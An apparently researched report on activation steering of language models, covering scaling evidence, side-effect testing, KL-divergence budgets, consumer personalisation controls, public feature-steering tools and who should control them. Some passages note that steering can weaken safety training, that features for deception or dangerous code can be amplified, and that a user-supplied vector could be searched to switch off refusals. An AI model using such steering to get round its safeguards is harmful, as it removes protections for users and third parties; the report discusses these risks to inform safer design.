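### Does steering get harder as models grow?

Few studies apply the same steering method to models of different sizes. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, did so with contrastive activation addition (CAA). They tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about whether to refuse a harmful request. They tried every layer, recorded the largest change in each model's answers and fitted the curve

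$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x},$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions. It gives an effect of 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest.

Ali and colleagues conclude that CAA becomes less effective as models grow. They suggest that a larger model does more computation after the vector is added, which weakens its effect. But nearly all the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on the curve they fitted, a trillion-parameter model would be no harder to steer than the 70-billion one. The curve is weak evidence, because it has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models. They also left testing stronger vectors for future work, so a larger model may just need a stronger one.

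*Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It tested each of four steering methods on four unwanted behaviours, including toxicity and sycophancy, and scored the answers on whether they showed the behaviour, made sense and used varied wording. The smaller model scored significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations, the larger one did in 2, and the other 6 were inconclusive.

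These results also concern steering towards bad behaviour. The larger model may resist toxicity in particular, in which case steering it away from a bad habit could be easier. Deshpande and colleagues caution that their finding may not apply to other model families.

At smaller sizes, by contrast, steering has been found to improve as models grow. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* classed 5 of 23 concepts as steerable in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 9 in one with 6.9 billion. The average effect of steering rose about 3.4-fold, but both measures levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Small models may not represent some concepts clearly enough to steer, a problem that would matter less as models grow.

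Steering has also had some effect at 70 billion parameters. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) tests a method that changes only selected parts of the activations. On three reasoning tests, the method raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points for a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 1.2 to 4.4 points for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both models already did well on two of the tests, so they had little room to improve on those.

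Desai and colleagues report steady, controllable shifts in five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, but they summarise the effect as a single average, so readers can't tell whether it depends on model size. One of the paper's speed tables still has a note to replace dummy values, so the measurements in that table need confirmation.

Together, these studies show no consistent trend with model size. They use different behaviours and measures, and the largest models they test are about a fourteenth the size of Kimi. There is even less evidence on weight changes. The mixture-of-experts edits described earlier were tested only up to 30 billion parameters, although the automated repairs by Chen and colleagues did carry over to larger models.

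### Steering Kimi during a coding task

In the Latent Space interview, Bissell demonstrated steering on Kimi K2 while it worked as a coding agent. He asked it to find out why a large program was slow. While it read the code, he amplified feature 43,205, which Goodfire had linked to Gen Z slang. Kimi's reasoning and answers were soon full of slang, but it was still calling tools. Bissell also mentioned features for conciseness and choice of programming language.

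This shows that someone can change a trillion-parameter agent's style partway through a task. But Bissell called the demonstration hacky and fragile, and a single run can't show how often steering works. It also can't show what else steering changes, since a slightly worse search for the bug is harder to notice than slang.

Goodfire's post on Kimi also gives no success rate and no measurement of side effects, only examples of steered text. It overstates the difference between steering and prompting, too. Cai and colleagues shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning substantially with a prompt alone, whereas the post claims that prompts generally affect a model's answers but not its reasoning.

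A later test in *vLLM-Lens* ran three lie-detection probes on Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. They processed 371 samples in 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs. That is about 71 minutes of GPU time, 18 times as much as a 27-billion-parameter model needed. The test shows that reading activations is practical at this size, but it did not involve steering. Goodfire's earlier work on R1 gave no success rates for steering either. Anthropic measured how steering affected Claude Opus 4.6 in its audits, but has not published the model's size.

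The missing figures may not favour steering. Deng told Latent Space that Goodfire's first steering product did worse than prompting and fine-tuning. The commercial use she described in most detail reads activations without changing them, to stop the Japanese retailer Rakuten from passing on customers' private information. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, interventions learned through training tended to balance effects and side effects better than simpler ones, so a fair test on Kimi should include both kinds.

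Such a test would be large but feasible. If Kimi normally solves 75% of a set of coding tasks, detecting a drop to 70% with reasonable confidence would take about 1,250 runs with steering and 1,250 without. If each run had 80,000 tokens, like those of Meek and colleagues, the total would be 200 million. That is a fifteenth of what Goodfire harvested, although Kimi would have to generate many of these tokens one at a time.

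## How can one tell that nothing else changed?

Counting solved tasks, as in the test of Kimi described above, would show whether steering makes an agent a worse programmer, but not whether the agent has also stopped asking for permission before it deletes files. Testers can't prove that an edit changed nothing else, because there are too many possible situations to test. They can only show that particular changes are absent or smaller than some limit, so the choice of tests matters as much as the number of runs.

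### A test plan

The table sets out a plan for the parcel robot after an edit that keeps it off flower beds.

| What to test | For the robot | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour in new situations | Gardens that played no part in the edit | Gardens where the edit backfires, if the average looks good |
| Closely related behaviours | Crossing lawns, going round puddles | Related habits that nobody thought to list |
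| General competence | Ordinary deliveries, on time | Skills outside the test |
| Safety behaviour | Giving way to children, obeying the stop button | Failures that appear only in unusual conditions |
| Long runs | Whole days of deliveries by the edited robot | Rare events, and harm that appears after the test ends |

The tester has to run the same tests on the original robot, since it also makes mistakes. Recording the type of each failure, as the CoinRun researchers did with deaths, helps because an improvement elsewhere can otherwise offset a new fault in the total. Repeated weight edits can do damage that a single edit doesn't, so the tester has to repeat the plan after each one.

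Anyone tuning the edit must also hold out some of the test cases. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) applied a strict version of this rule to contrastive activation addition (CAA), using seven behaviours and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

1. Build the steering vector from one set of examples.
2. Choose the layer using different examples of the same behaviour.
3. Choose the strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping losses on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
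4. Freeze these choices and test them on new questions. If the edit fails, don't adjust it and try again.

The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on new examples (a gain of 0.124) as on the examples used for tuning (0.125). Competence was preserved less reliably. With a budget of 1 point, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed both checks.

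Some of the failures at 1 point may be false alarms, as Raj acknowledges, because an edit passed only if the whole margin of error fell within the budget. If an edit changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, accuracy stays the same but the margin of error is about 1 point, so a harmless edit could fail.

### Side effects that tests have found

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) carried out the widest survey of related behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards or away from about 50 behaviours each, and another language model scored the answers on 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. Over the full range of usable steering strengths, a typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4, while steering in random directions changed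 scores by about 0.007.

About 64% of the variation in these side effects came from a single pattern, the model giving fuller or terser answers. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, because human raters confirmed the scoring model's ordering on only 4 of 15 main behaviours.

Agents can show a similar overlap. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter model in 50 tool-use scenarios and found that five traits behaved like a single axis of agency. A user who wants more persistence may therefore also get an agent that asks fewer questions. The scenarios lasted at most five turns and used prepared tool responses, so they could not show what happens when an early mistake changes the agent's environment.

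The effect of steering on competence depends heavily on the method and the test. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method kept Llama-3.3-70B within about 3 points of its original score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Another lowered the score by 16 points when steering towards honesty, because it treated neutral text as dishonest and corrected it too. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, mostly preserved test scores, but within one range of angles the scores dropped on every test.

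An average can also hide a loss in one subject. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge arguments by their logic and ignore whether the content was believable. Scores fell sharply on factual subjects but often held up better on formal logic. Raj's edits with the 3-point budget also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the budget, by 10.24 points on average. Each edit was tested on only 64 of these problems, and the drop was statistically significant for just 14 of the 56 edits. A test of any one of the other 42 would have found no significant change, but that would not show that accuracy had stayed the same.

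Changing the weights has side effects too. The table shows new results from *Does Steering Break Your Model?* for Gemma-2-2B. The ratings for the wanted concept and for relevance to the request run from 0 to 2, as in *AxBench*. The edits came from English examples, and the last column averages the results of tests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in the concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages |
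|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR, a learned steering method | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

LoRA and A-PSR added more of the concept than prompting did, but they also reduced relevance more. The fine-tuning figures are less certain because they cover 13 concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods. For 11 of the 13 methods compared, relevance fell more in the other languages than in English, although the concept usually still appeared. Testing only whether the edit works in new situations would miss this drop in relevance.

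Some interventions weaken a model's safety training even when their purpose is unrelated to safety, so every edit needs safety tests. The side effects can also be hard to predict. *SteeringSafety* (2025), which tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, reports a case in which steering towards moral judgement increased bias.

Longer answers reveal faults that multiple-choice questions can't. When Raj let the models write freely, steering changed sycophancy in the intended direction, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both increased hallucination. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer was unfinished after 4,096 tokens. All 12 involved Llama 3.1. An agent with a fault like this could run forever without finishing its task.

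### Why rare effects are expensive to exclude

Suppose an edited agent completes 300 test runs without deleting the wrong file. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day would still delete the wrong file about 50 times a day.

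In general, $n$ runs without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000. This assumes that the runs resemble real use, so three hundred deliveries in summer are little evidence of how the robot drives on ice.

It takes even more runs to show that an edit has made a rare failure more common. If the rate is $p_1$ before the edit and $p_2$ after it, each group needs about

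$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the formula gives about 23,500 runs with the edit and 23,500 without. At 80,000 tokens per run, as in the reward-hacking experiment by Meek and colleagues, that is about 3.8 billion tokens, more than Goodfire recorded from Kimi.

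Looking for many side effects at once requires even more runs. The study of the 35-billion-parameter agent covered 35 conditions. With the usual 5% threshold, one would expect nearly two of them to look significant by chance, so the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.14%. In the example above, the lower threshold would roughly double the number of runs, to about 49,000 per group.

Testers can avoid most of this effort if they know where a failure is likely. Suppose the agent gets an opportunity to delete a wrong file in only one run out of 50. Starting every test from a saved copy of such a moment raises the two failure rates from 0.1% and 0.2% to 5% and 10%, so about 430 runs per group are enough. However, these tests can't detect failures that begin anywhere else.

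### Forecasting side effects before steering

Predicting side effects could help testers decide where to look. A common shortcut is to compare the vectors for two behaviours, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity explains at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the effects are not symmetrical. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

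Their alternative predicts the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i).$$

Here $v_i$ is the steering vector, $W$ estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and $r_j$ is a probe for the other behaviour at that later layer. If $Wv_i = (0.5, -1)$ and $r_j = (0.2, 0.6)$, their dot product is −0.5, which forecasts a decrease in behaviour $j$. Calculating $W$ and the probes took at most 2,039 ordinary answers per model, whereas measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered answers.

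For the 10% of side effects with the strongest forecasts, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. A simple ranking of behaviours by how easily other steering changes them was better at finding the largest side effects, but it requires earlier steering experiments. Forecasts that are wrong about a quarter of the time can help decide which behaviours to test first, but they can't replace the tests.

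*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) made similar forecasts for individual features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The study used 300 features from each of four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. It measured whether steering a feature had a consistent effect in different contexts and how many other features it disturbed. The forecasts used properties calculated without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of its neighbours.

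Duan then compared features with good and bad forecasts on new text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features with good forecasts disturbed about a quarter fewer others for the same size of effect, but their effects were no more consistent. In Pythia-70M, their effects were more consistent, but they did not clearly disturb fewer features. They did better on both measures in GPT-2-small, while in Gemma-2-2B there was only a small reduction in disturbance. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so a user would have to fit the forecast again for each one. Duan steered a single token at a time and counted disturbed features, so the study doesn't show whether the forecasts predict changes in an agent's behaviour.

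### Benchmarks that mislead

A developer might instead choose an SAE that scores well on a standard benchmark. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the tests in SAEBench, the most widely used set, and advises against using two of them, both closely related to editing. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes features linked to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms detection of that category more than detection of others. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures whether removing features can correct a biased classifier.

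With one common setting, repeating TPP on the same SAE gave an average score of 0.094, but two single scores had to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. When more features were removed, both TPP and SCR scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin also used artificial data with known true features, and a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones.

The most reliable test trains probes on a few SAE features, using 113 datasets. It can distinguish SAEs that differ by about 0.01 in accuracy, but it is less reliable at distinguishing variants of the same design. It measures detection, which *AxBench* found to be a poor predictor of steering, so the edit itself still needs testing even when the SAE scores well.

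### What a KL budget guarantees

KL divergence seems to avoid the problem of choosing tests, because it covers every possible action. A developer can set a limit, such as an average of 0.1 per decision, and weaken the edit until the divergence is within it. This works well for controlling the edit's strength, as Poupart and colleagues found in their grid world.

A budget also gives a real guarantee, but a weak one for long runs. As *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) explains, the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. The same holds for an agent's decisions if its surroundings respond to each action as before. With an average of $\kappa$ per decision over the edited agent's own runs, a run of $T$ decisions has a total divergence of $T\kappa$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability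 of any event $E$ in the run can change:

$$|P_{\text{new}}(E) - P_{\text{old}}(E)| \le \sqrt{\frac{T\kappa}{2}}.$$

For a run of 50 decisions with $\kappa = 0.0001$, the limit is 0.05, so the chance of deleting a wrong file can rise by at most 5 percentage points. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the limit reaches 1 after 20 decisions and no longer rules out any increase.

The average can also hide a reversal in a rare situation. Suppose an agent meets a certain kind of file once in every 1,000 decisions, and an edit raises its probability of deleting that file from 0.01 to 0.99. The divergence there is $0.98 \ln 99$, or about 4.5, but it adds only 0.0045 to the average, less than a twentieth of a budget of 0.1.

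Researchers have known about this weakness for years. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used training method, starts with a limit on the divergence in every situation, then replaces it with a limit on the average because that is more practical. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that the average limit still bounds how much reward an update can lose, but that bound doesn't protect flowers if the reward ignores them. Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues propose a different measure for training in *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (2026), because limiting the average divergence doesn't directly prevent rare, large changes. A tester can at least report the largest divergences and the situations where they occur, along with the average.

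KL divergence also doesn't measure what a change means. Replacing "colour" with "color" can add as much divergence as replacing "keep" with "delete". *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) scaled 960 steering directions for Qwen3-14B to a divergence of about 0.1 on neutral prompts, and the directions had very different effects on a test of sycophancy. A CAA vector scaled this way moved the average score by 4.23 in the wanted direction, and its reverse moved it by 3.90 in the other. Even with the original vector, the scores on 7 of the 128 questions moved by at least 1.5 in the wrong direction. The divergence was also controlled only on the neutral prompts, and over just 16 tokens of each answer.

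### What to show the user

Few users will want to read divergences, but a program could use them to build a preview. It would run both versions of the agent on recorded situations and list the decisions that change, largest changes first. The owner of the parcel robot might see 40 flower beds it now avoids, followed by two driveways where it now stops and waits. She could accept the first group and reject the second, which would give the developer examples for improving the edit. Since recordings contain only situations the old robot reached, the preview should also include some complete runs by the new one.

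The program could show each measured side effect next to the preview with its margin of error, such as "2% fewer parcels on time, plus or minus 3%". It could also show the largest increase in accidents that the tests could have missed. A user who saw only "no side effects found" could not tell whether the tests had covered 30 runs or 30,000.

The undo button needs a test as well. The program could save the edit with the exact version of the model it belongs to, then switch the edit off and replay the recorded situations. If the action probabilities don't return to their old values, something else has changed, such as a later edit or an update to the model.

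## What controls do users of large models have today?

Today's controls are much simpler than such a preview. Users of ChatGPT and Claude can write standing instructions, manage what the assistant remembers and adjust how it writes. Public tools for changing a model's features work mainly on open models.

### Instructions, memory and personalities

Written instructions are the most general control. ChatGPT applies a user's custom instructions to every chat, with a limit of 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions for Claude and separate ones for each project. Developers can get a similar effect with a system message, text their program places before the conversation. A user could write "never delete a failing test without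 asking", but this would not change the model's weights, and the model might not comply.

Memory features collect this kind of information from conversations. ChatGPT's users can ask what it remembers or tell it to forget something (OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI rebuilt the system in June 2026, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion* reports that users can check and correct a summary of what it draws on. Claude also keeps a running summary that users can view and edit (Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*). Turning off ChatGPT's memory doesn't delete old chats, so the same information can return when the user turns it back on. To remove a fact as fully as possible, the user also has to delete the chats and files it came from.

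ChatGPT also has ready-made personalities. In September 2026, the choices besides the default were Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI says that a personality doesn't change what ChatGPT can do, its safety rules, or the style of code or emails the user requests. Since December 2025, users have also been able to choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported.

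OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes these settings only as styles that ChatGPT will try to follow. They may look like sliders for steering vectors, but the description doesn't explain how they work internally. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality* provides sample prompt instructions for developers who want similar personalities in their own agents.

According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, Anthropic is removing most of Claude's preset styles (Concise, Explanatory and Formal). The Learning style becomes a skill, which is a reusable set of instructions. Styles that users wrote themselves also become skills, and these stay off until the user enables them.

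Someone who uses ChatGPT as an agent can also limit its access. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that determine when ChatGPT may read a connected account or act on the user's behalf. If software outside the model enforces such a limit, the limit holds even when the model doesn't follow an instruction. However, blocking an action doesn't change the agent's tendency to attempt it.

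All these settings also depend on the product around them. In November 2026, OpenAI began testing a merger of ChatGPT's chat and work modes. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* takes its title from an early user's complaint. A few complaints illustrate that a user can lose a carefully adjusted style without changing any setting, but they don't show how common the problem is.

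### A habit that escaped its setting

One of ChatGPT's former personalities affected far more people than those who chose it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI looked into ChatGPT's verbal habits after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. It found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before GPT-5.1 came out.

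The investigation led to a personality called Nerdy, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Nerdy's responses had about 78 times as many mentions each, on average, as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI had created Nerdy with a written prompt and with a reward during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that didn't.

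OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because the company reused the model's answers as training data. The post doesn't compare the model with one trained without the reward, so the evidence for this cause is strong but circumstantial.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which also developed the habit. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding agent, and published a command that lets users launch Codex without that instruction. This is a rare case in which a developer traced one small behaviour of a widely used model to its training and gave some users a switch for it. The switch changes only the instructions, so the habit remains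 in the weights whether or not it shows.

### Public controls over features

In May 2024, Anthropic let visitors to its website talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Users could turn this version on but couldn't choose another feature or change how strongly it was amplified. When someone asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll (Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*). When the programmer Simon Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate" (Willison, in *Golden Gate Claude*). Anthropic took this version offline after 24 hours.

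The edit, which Anthropic called precise and surgical, acted on one identified feature, but the model then mentioned the bridge in its answers to most questions. That effect would be too broad for a user trying to change just one of the model's habits.

Goodfire gave users more choice in September 2024 with a chat interface for Llama 3 8B, described in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The interface calculated which features had most influenced a token in the model's answer and offered them as controls. A user could set each feature's activation anywhere between the highest value Goodfire had recorded for it and the negative of that value.

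Some features worked reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Changing one feature was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant changing several, which makes it harder for a user to remove a habit. The dictionary contained near-duplicates, and Goodfire suspects that the model can also restore a single suppressed feature.

Later in 2024, Goodfire released similar controls for Llama 3.3 70B, which developers could also use from their own programs. One function searched for features that would produce a requested behaviour and set their strengths automatically. Goodfire deprecated its demo interface and this developer service in February 2026, and now promotes Silico, a platform for people who build models. However, its sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B have been available to download since January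 2025, as Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* explains.

Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets people search and examine more than 50 million features and vectors and use them to steer models. Its collection covers models from GPT-2 Small to recent reasoning models and includes Goodfire's sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B. The site was still active in late November 2026.

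| Control | What it changes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory in ChatGPT and Claude | Information the model receives | Running |
| ChatGPT's personalities and characteristics | Writing style | Running |
| Claude's preset styles | Writing style | Giving way to skills |
| Golden Gate Claude | One feature of Claude 3 Sonnet | Closed after 24 hours in 2024 |
| Goodfire's public Llama interfaces | Chosen features | Deprecated in February 2026 |
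| Neuronpedia | Chosen features and vectors in open models | Running in November 2026 |

### One session, from search to comparison

Suppose a user wants a model to talk like a pirate. On Neuronpedia, the session would have four steps.

1. **Search for a feature.** The user types "talks like a pirate", and the site looks for features whose labels have a similar meaning. The user can also enter a line of pirate speech and see which features it activates most, in case the labels use different words.
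2. **Read its examples.** The feature's page displays the passages that activate it most, the tokens it makes more likely and how often it is active. The user can test it on new sentences too. If a history of piracy activates it as strongly as "ahoy, matey", it probably represents the subject rather than the way of speaking.
3. **Set a strength.** It makes sense to start low and keep the other settings fixed. These include the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the seed, which makes the random choices repeatable.
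4. **Compare outputs.** The user asks the same question without steering and at several strengths.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* reports Goodfire's results for the last step, using the company's own interface and a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.4, the answer contained a little pirate speech. At about 0.5, the style changed completely. At 0.6, most facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1, many facts were wrong, and some quantities were converted into nautical units such as knots. At 1.4, every factual claim was false.

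Goodfire had asked Claude to rate whether each answer was coherent and sounded like a pirate, but not whether it was accurate. Claude therefore gave the answer at 1.4 a high score even though it was factually wrong. A user who judges only the style could make the same mistake.

Reading the examples can't replace this comparison, since amplifying a feature can have an unexpected effect, as it did for Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen.

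### What user studies have found

Few studies have compared steering controls with prompting. The two most relevant had 30 participants in total, and neither involved an agent that uses tools.

*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing program that proposes its own sliders. The program has a language model generate 30 answers to the user's prompt and records the model's average activations for each. It then finds up to three directions along which these averages differ most. A second language model compares answers from the two ends of each direction and gives the direction a name, such as "Formality" or "Urgency". Moving a slider adds its direction to the first model's activations.

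Sixteen people revised the same five drafts twice, once by prompting and once with sliders. Both interfaces used Qwen3.5-4B. The ratings in the table are medians on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Prompting | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5 | 2 |
| Effort | 6 | 2 |
| Frustration | 5 | 2 |
| Participants' rating of their own success | 6 | 6 |
| Average time per task | 5.72 minutes | 3.22 minutes |

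The sliders also gave people ideas. Fifteen of the 16 participants said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One, who wanted a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the words for it, liked a slider called "Dissonance". People were less sure that the sliders changed only what their labels described, giving this a median rating of 4.5, not clearly above the neutral 4. Eleven participants preferred the sliders overall, but a majority that small could be due to chance.

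The savings in time and effort are convincing for this task, but steering may not have caused them. The slider interface suggested changes and the prompting interface didn't. Buttons such as "make it more formal", which add a sentence to the prompt, might have helped as much. Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that their comparison doesn't separate automatically discovered sliders from sliders that a designer or a language model might propose. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared ordinary prompting with sliders and menus that adjust preferences in the user's prompt, in a study of 12 people. Mallavarapu and Gu cite it as evidence that such controls, which need no access to activations, make preferences easier to adjust.

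Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, studied everyday planning, such as choosing a restaurant. They built three ways to set a steering strength between, for example, "budget" and "luxury":

- With SELECT, users move a slider during the conversation.
- With CALIBRATE, they choose between sample answers beforehand until the setting stops changing.
- With LEARN, the program adjusts the strength in the background according to how positively they respond.

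In a study with 14 participants, Bo and colleagues report that steering could match people's underlying preferences better than prompting alone when the chatbot knows nothing about them yet. Participants differed in how much control they wanted and how long they thought a setting should last, so no single design suited everyone.

Both studies concern matters of taste, where users can see at once whether they like the result. Neither study had participants try to remove an unwanted behaviour, as the players who patched the Super Mario bot did, or measured whether participants could predict a control's side effects.

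### Who should hold the controls?

Bo and colleagues argue for personalisation on the grounds that developers train models for an average user and that many people struggle to describe what they want. In their example, a woman with little money writes that she wants to treat herself, and the chatbot suggests a Michelin-starred restaurant. A lasting "budget" setting would keep the suggestion within her range. Memory or a written instruction could do the same, but only if she thinks to mention her budget. Bo and colleagues also cite research in which people valued explicit control over recommendations, which supports an argument from autonomy.

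Goodfire argued for outside scrutiny in 2024, saying that people can only understand this technology in detail by using it and that open tools would speed up research. The goblin case lends this some support, since OpenAI investigated partly because users complained. It also shows that unexpected side effects occur when only the developer has the controls.

Misuse is the most obvious objection, and Goodfire removed features it considered harmful. It removed about 30% of the features for its 8-billion-parameter model and 3.5% for its 70-billion-parameter model, though these figures include features that never activated. Anthropic noted in 2024 that its technique could also change the strength of features for dangerous code or deception. It hoped to use this to make models safer, but a user could use the same control to make them less safe.

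Goodfire replied that releasing SAEs for the open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons, because those models weren't capable enough. This argument becomes weaker as open models improve. Another reply is that anyone with an open model's weights can make a steering vector in minutes, so filtering a website's features stops only casual misuse. This is no reason to give users the same power over a closed model.

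A second objection is that the effects are unpredictable even when the user means well, as with the weakened safeguards that Goyal and Daumé III found. Mallavarapu and Gu respond by treating each slider as a guess that the user can test, with sample texts, highlighted changes and a reset button. That works for a paragraph, but the highlighted text won't show a weakened safeguard, and a reset button can't undo an email that an agent has already sent.

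Less attention has gone to who is responsible if, for example, a user turns down a coding agent's caution and the agent deletes a colleague's files. OpenAI largely avoids this problem by saying that its personalities leave safety rules and abilities unchanged. A company could not promise the same for a control over caution or persistence. A log of who changed which setting would help establish what happened, but the company would still have chosen to offer the setting, and the colleague would never have agreed to it.

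### What a provider could offer for a closed model

When a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't record its activations, make their own vectors or check the company's claims about the model's features. They also can't keep an old version running after the company withdraws it. Bo and colleagues therefore worked only with open models, of up to 9 billion parameters.

Users can operate a control on a closed-weight model if the provider runs it for them. Golden Gate Claude showed this in 2024, and inference servers can now apply a different steering vector to each request with a modest loss of speed. The safest version would be a short menu of features that the provider has tested, each with a maximum strength. Letting users upload any vector would be much riskier, because someone could search for one that switches off refusals.

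Even a short menu needs limits on combinations. Ten sliders with five positions each have $5^{10}$ settings, nearly 10 million, which is far more than anyone could test. If users can move only two sliders at a time, there are 761 settings, which a provider could test automatically on short answers. Testing an agent on long tasks at each setting would still be expensive, so a provider might begin with style features and use permissions outside the model to limit actions.

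Researchers studying a model's safety need more features than the public menu offers. Goodfire let them apply for access to the features it had removed from public view. A provider of a closed model could offer similar access on its own servers without releasing the weights.
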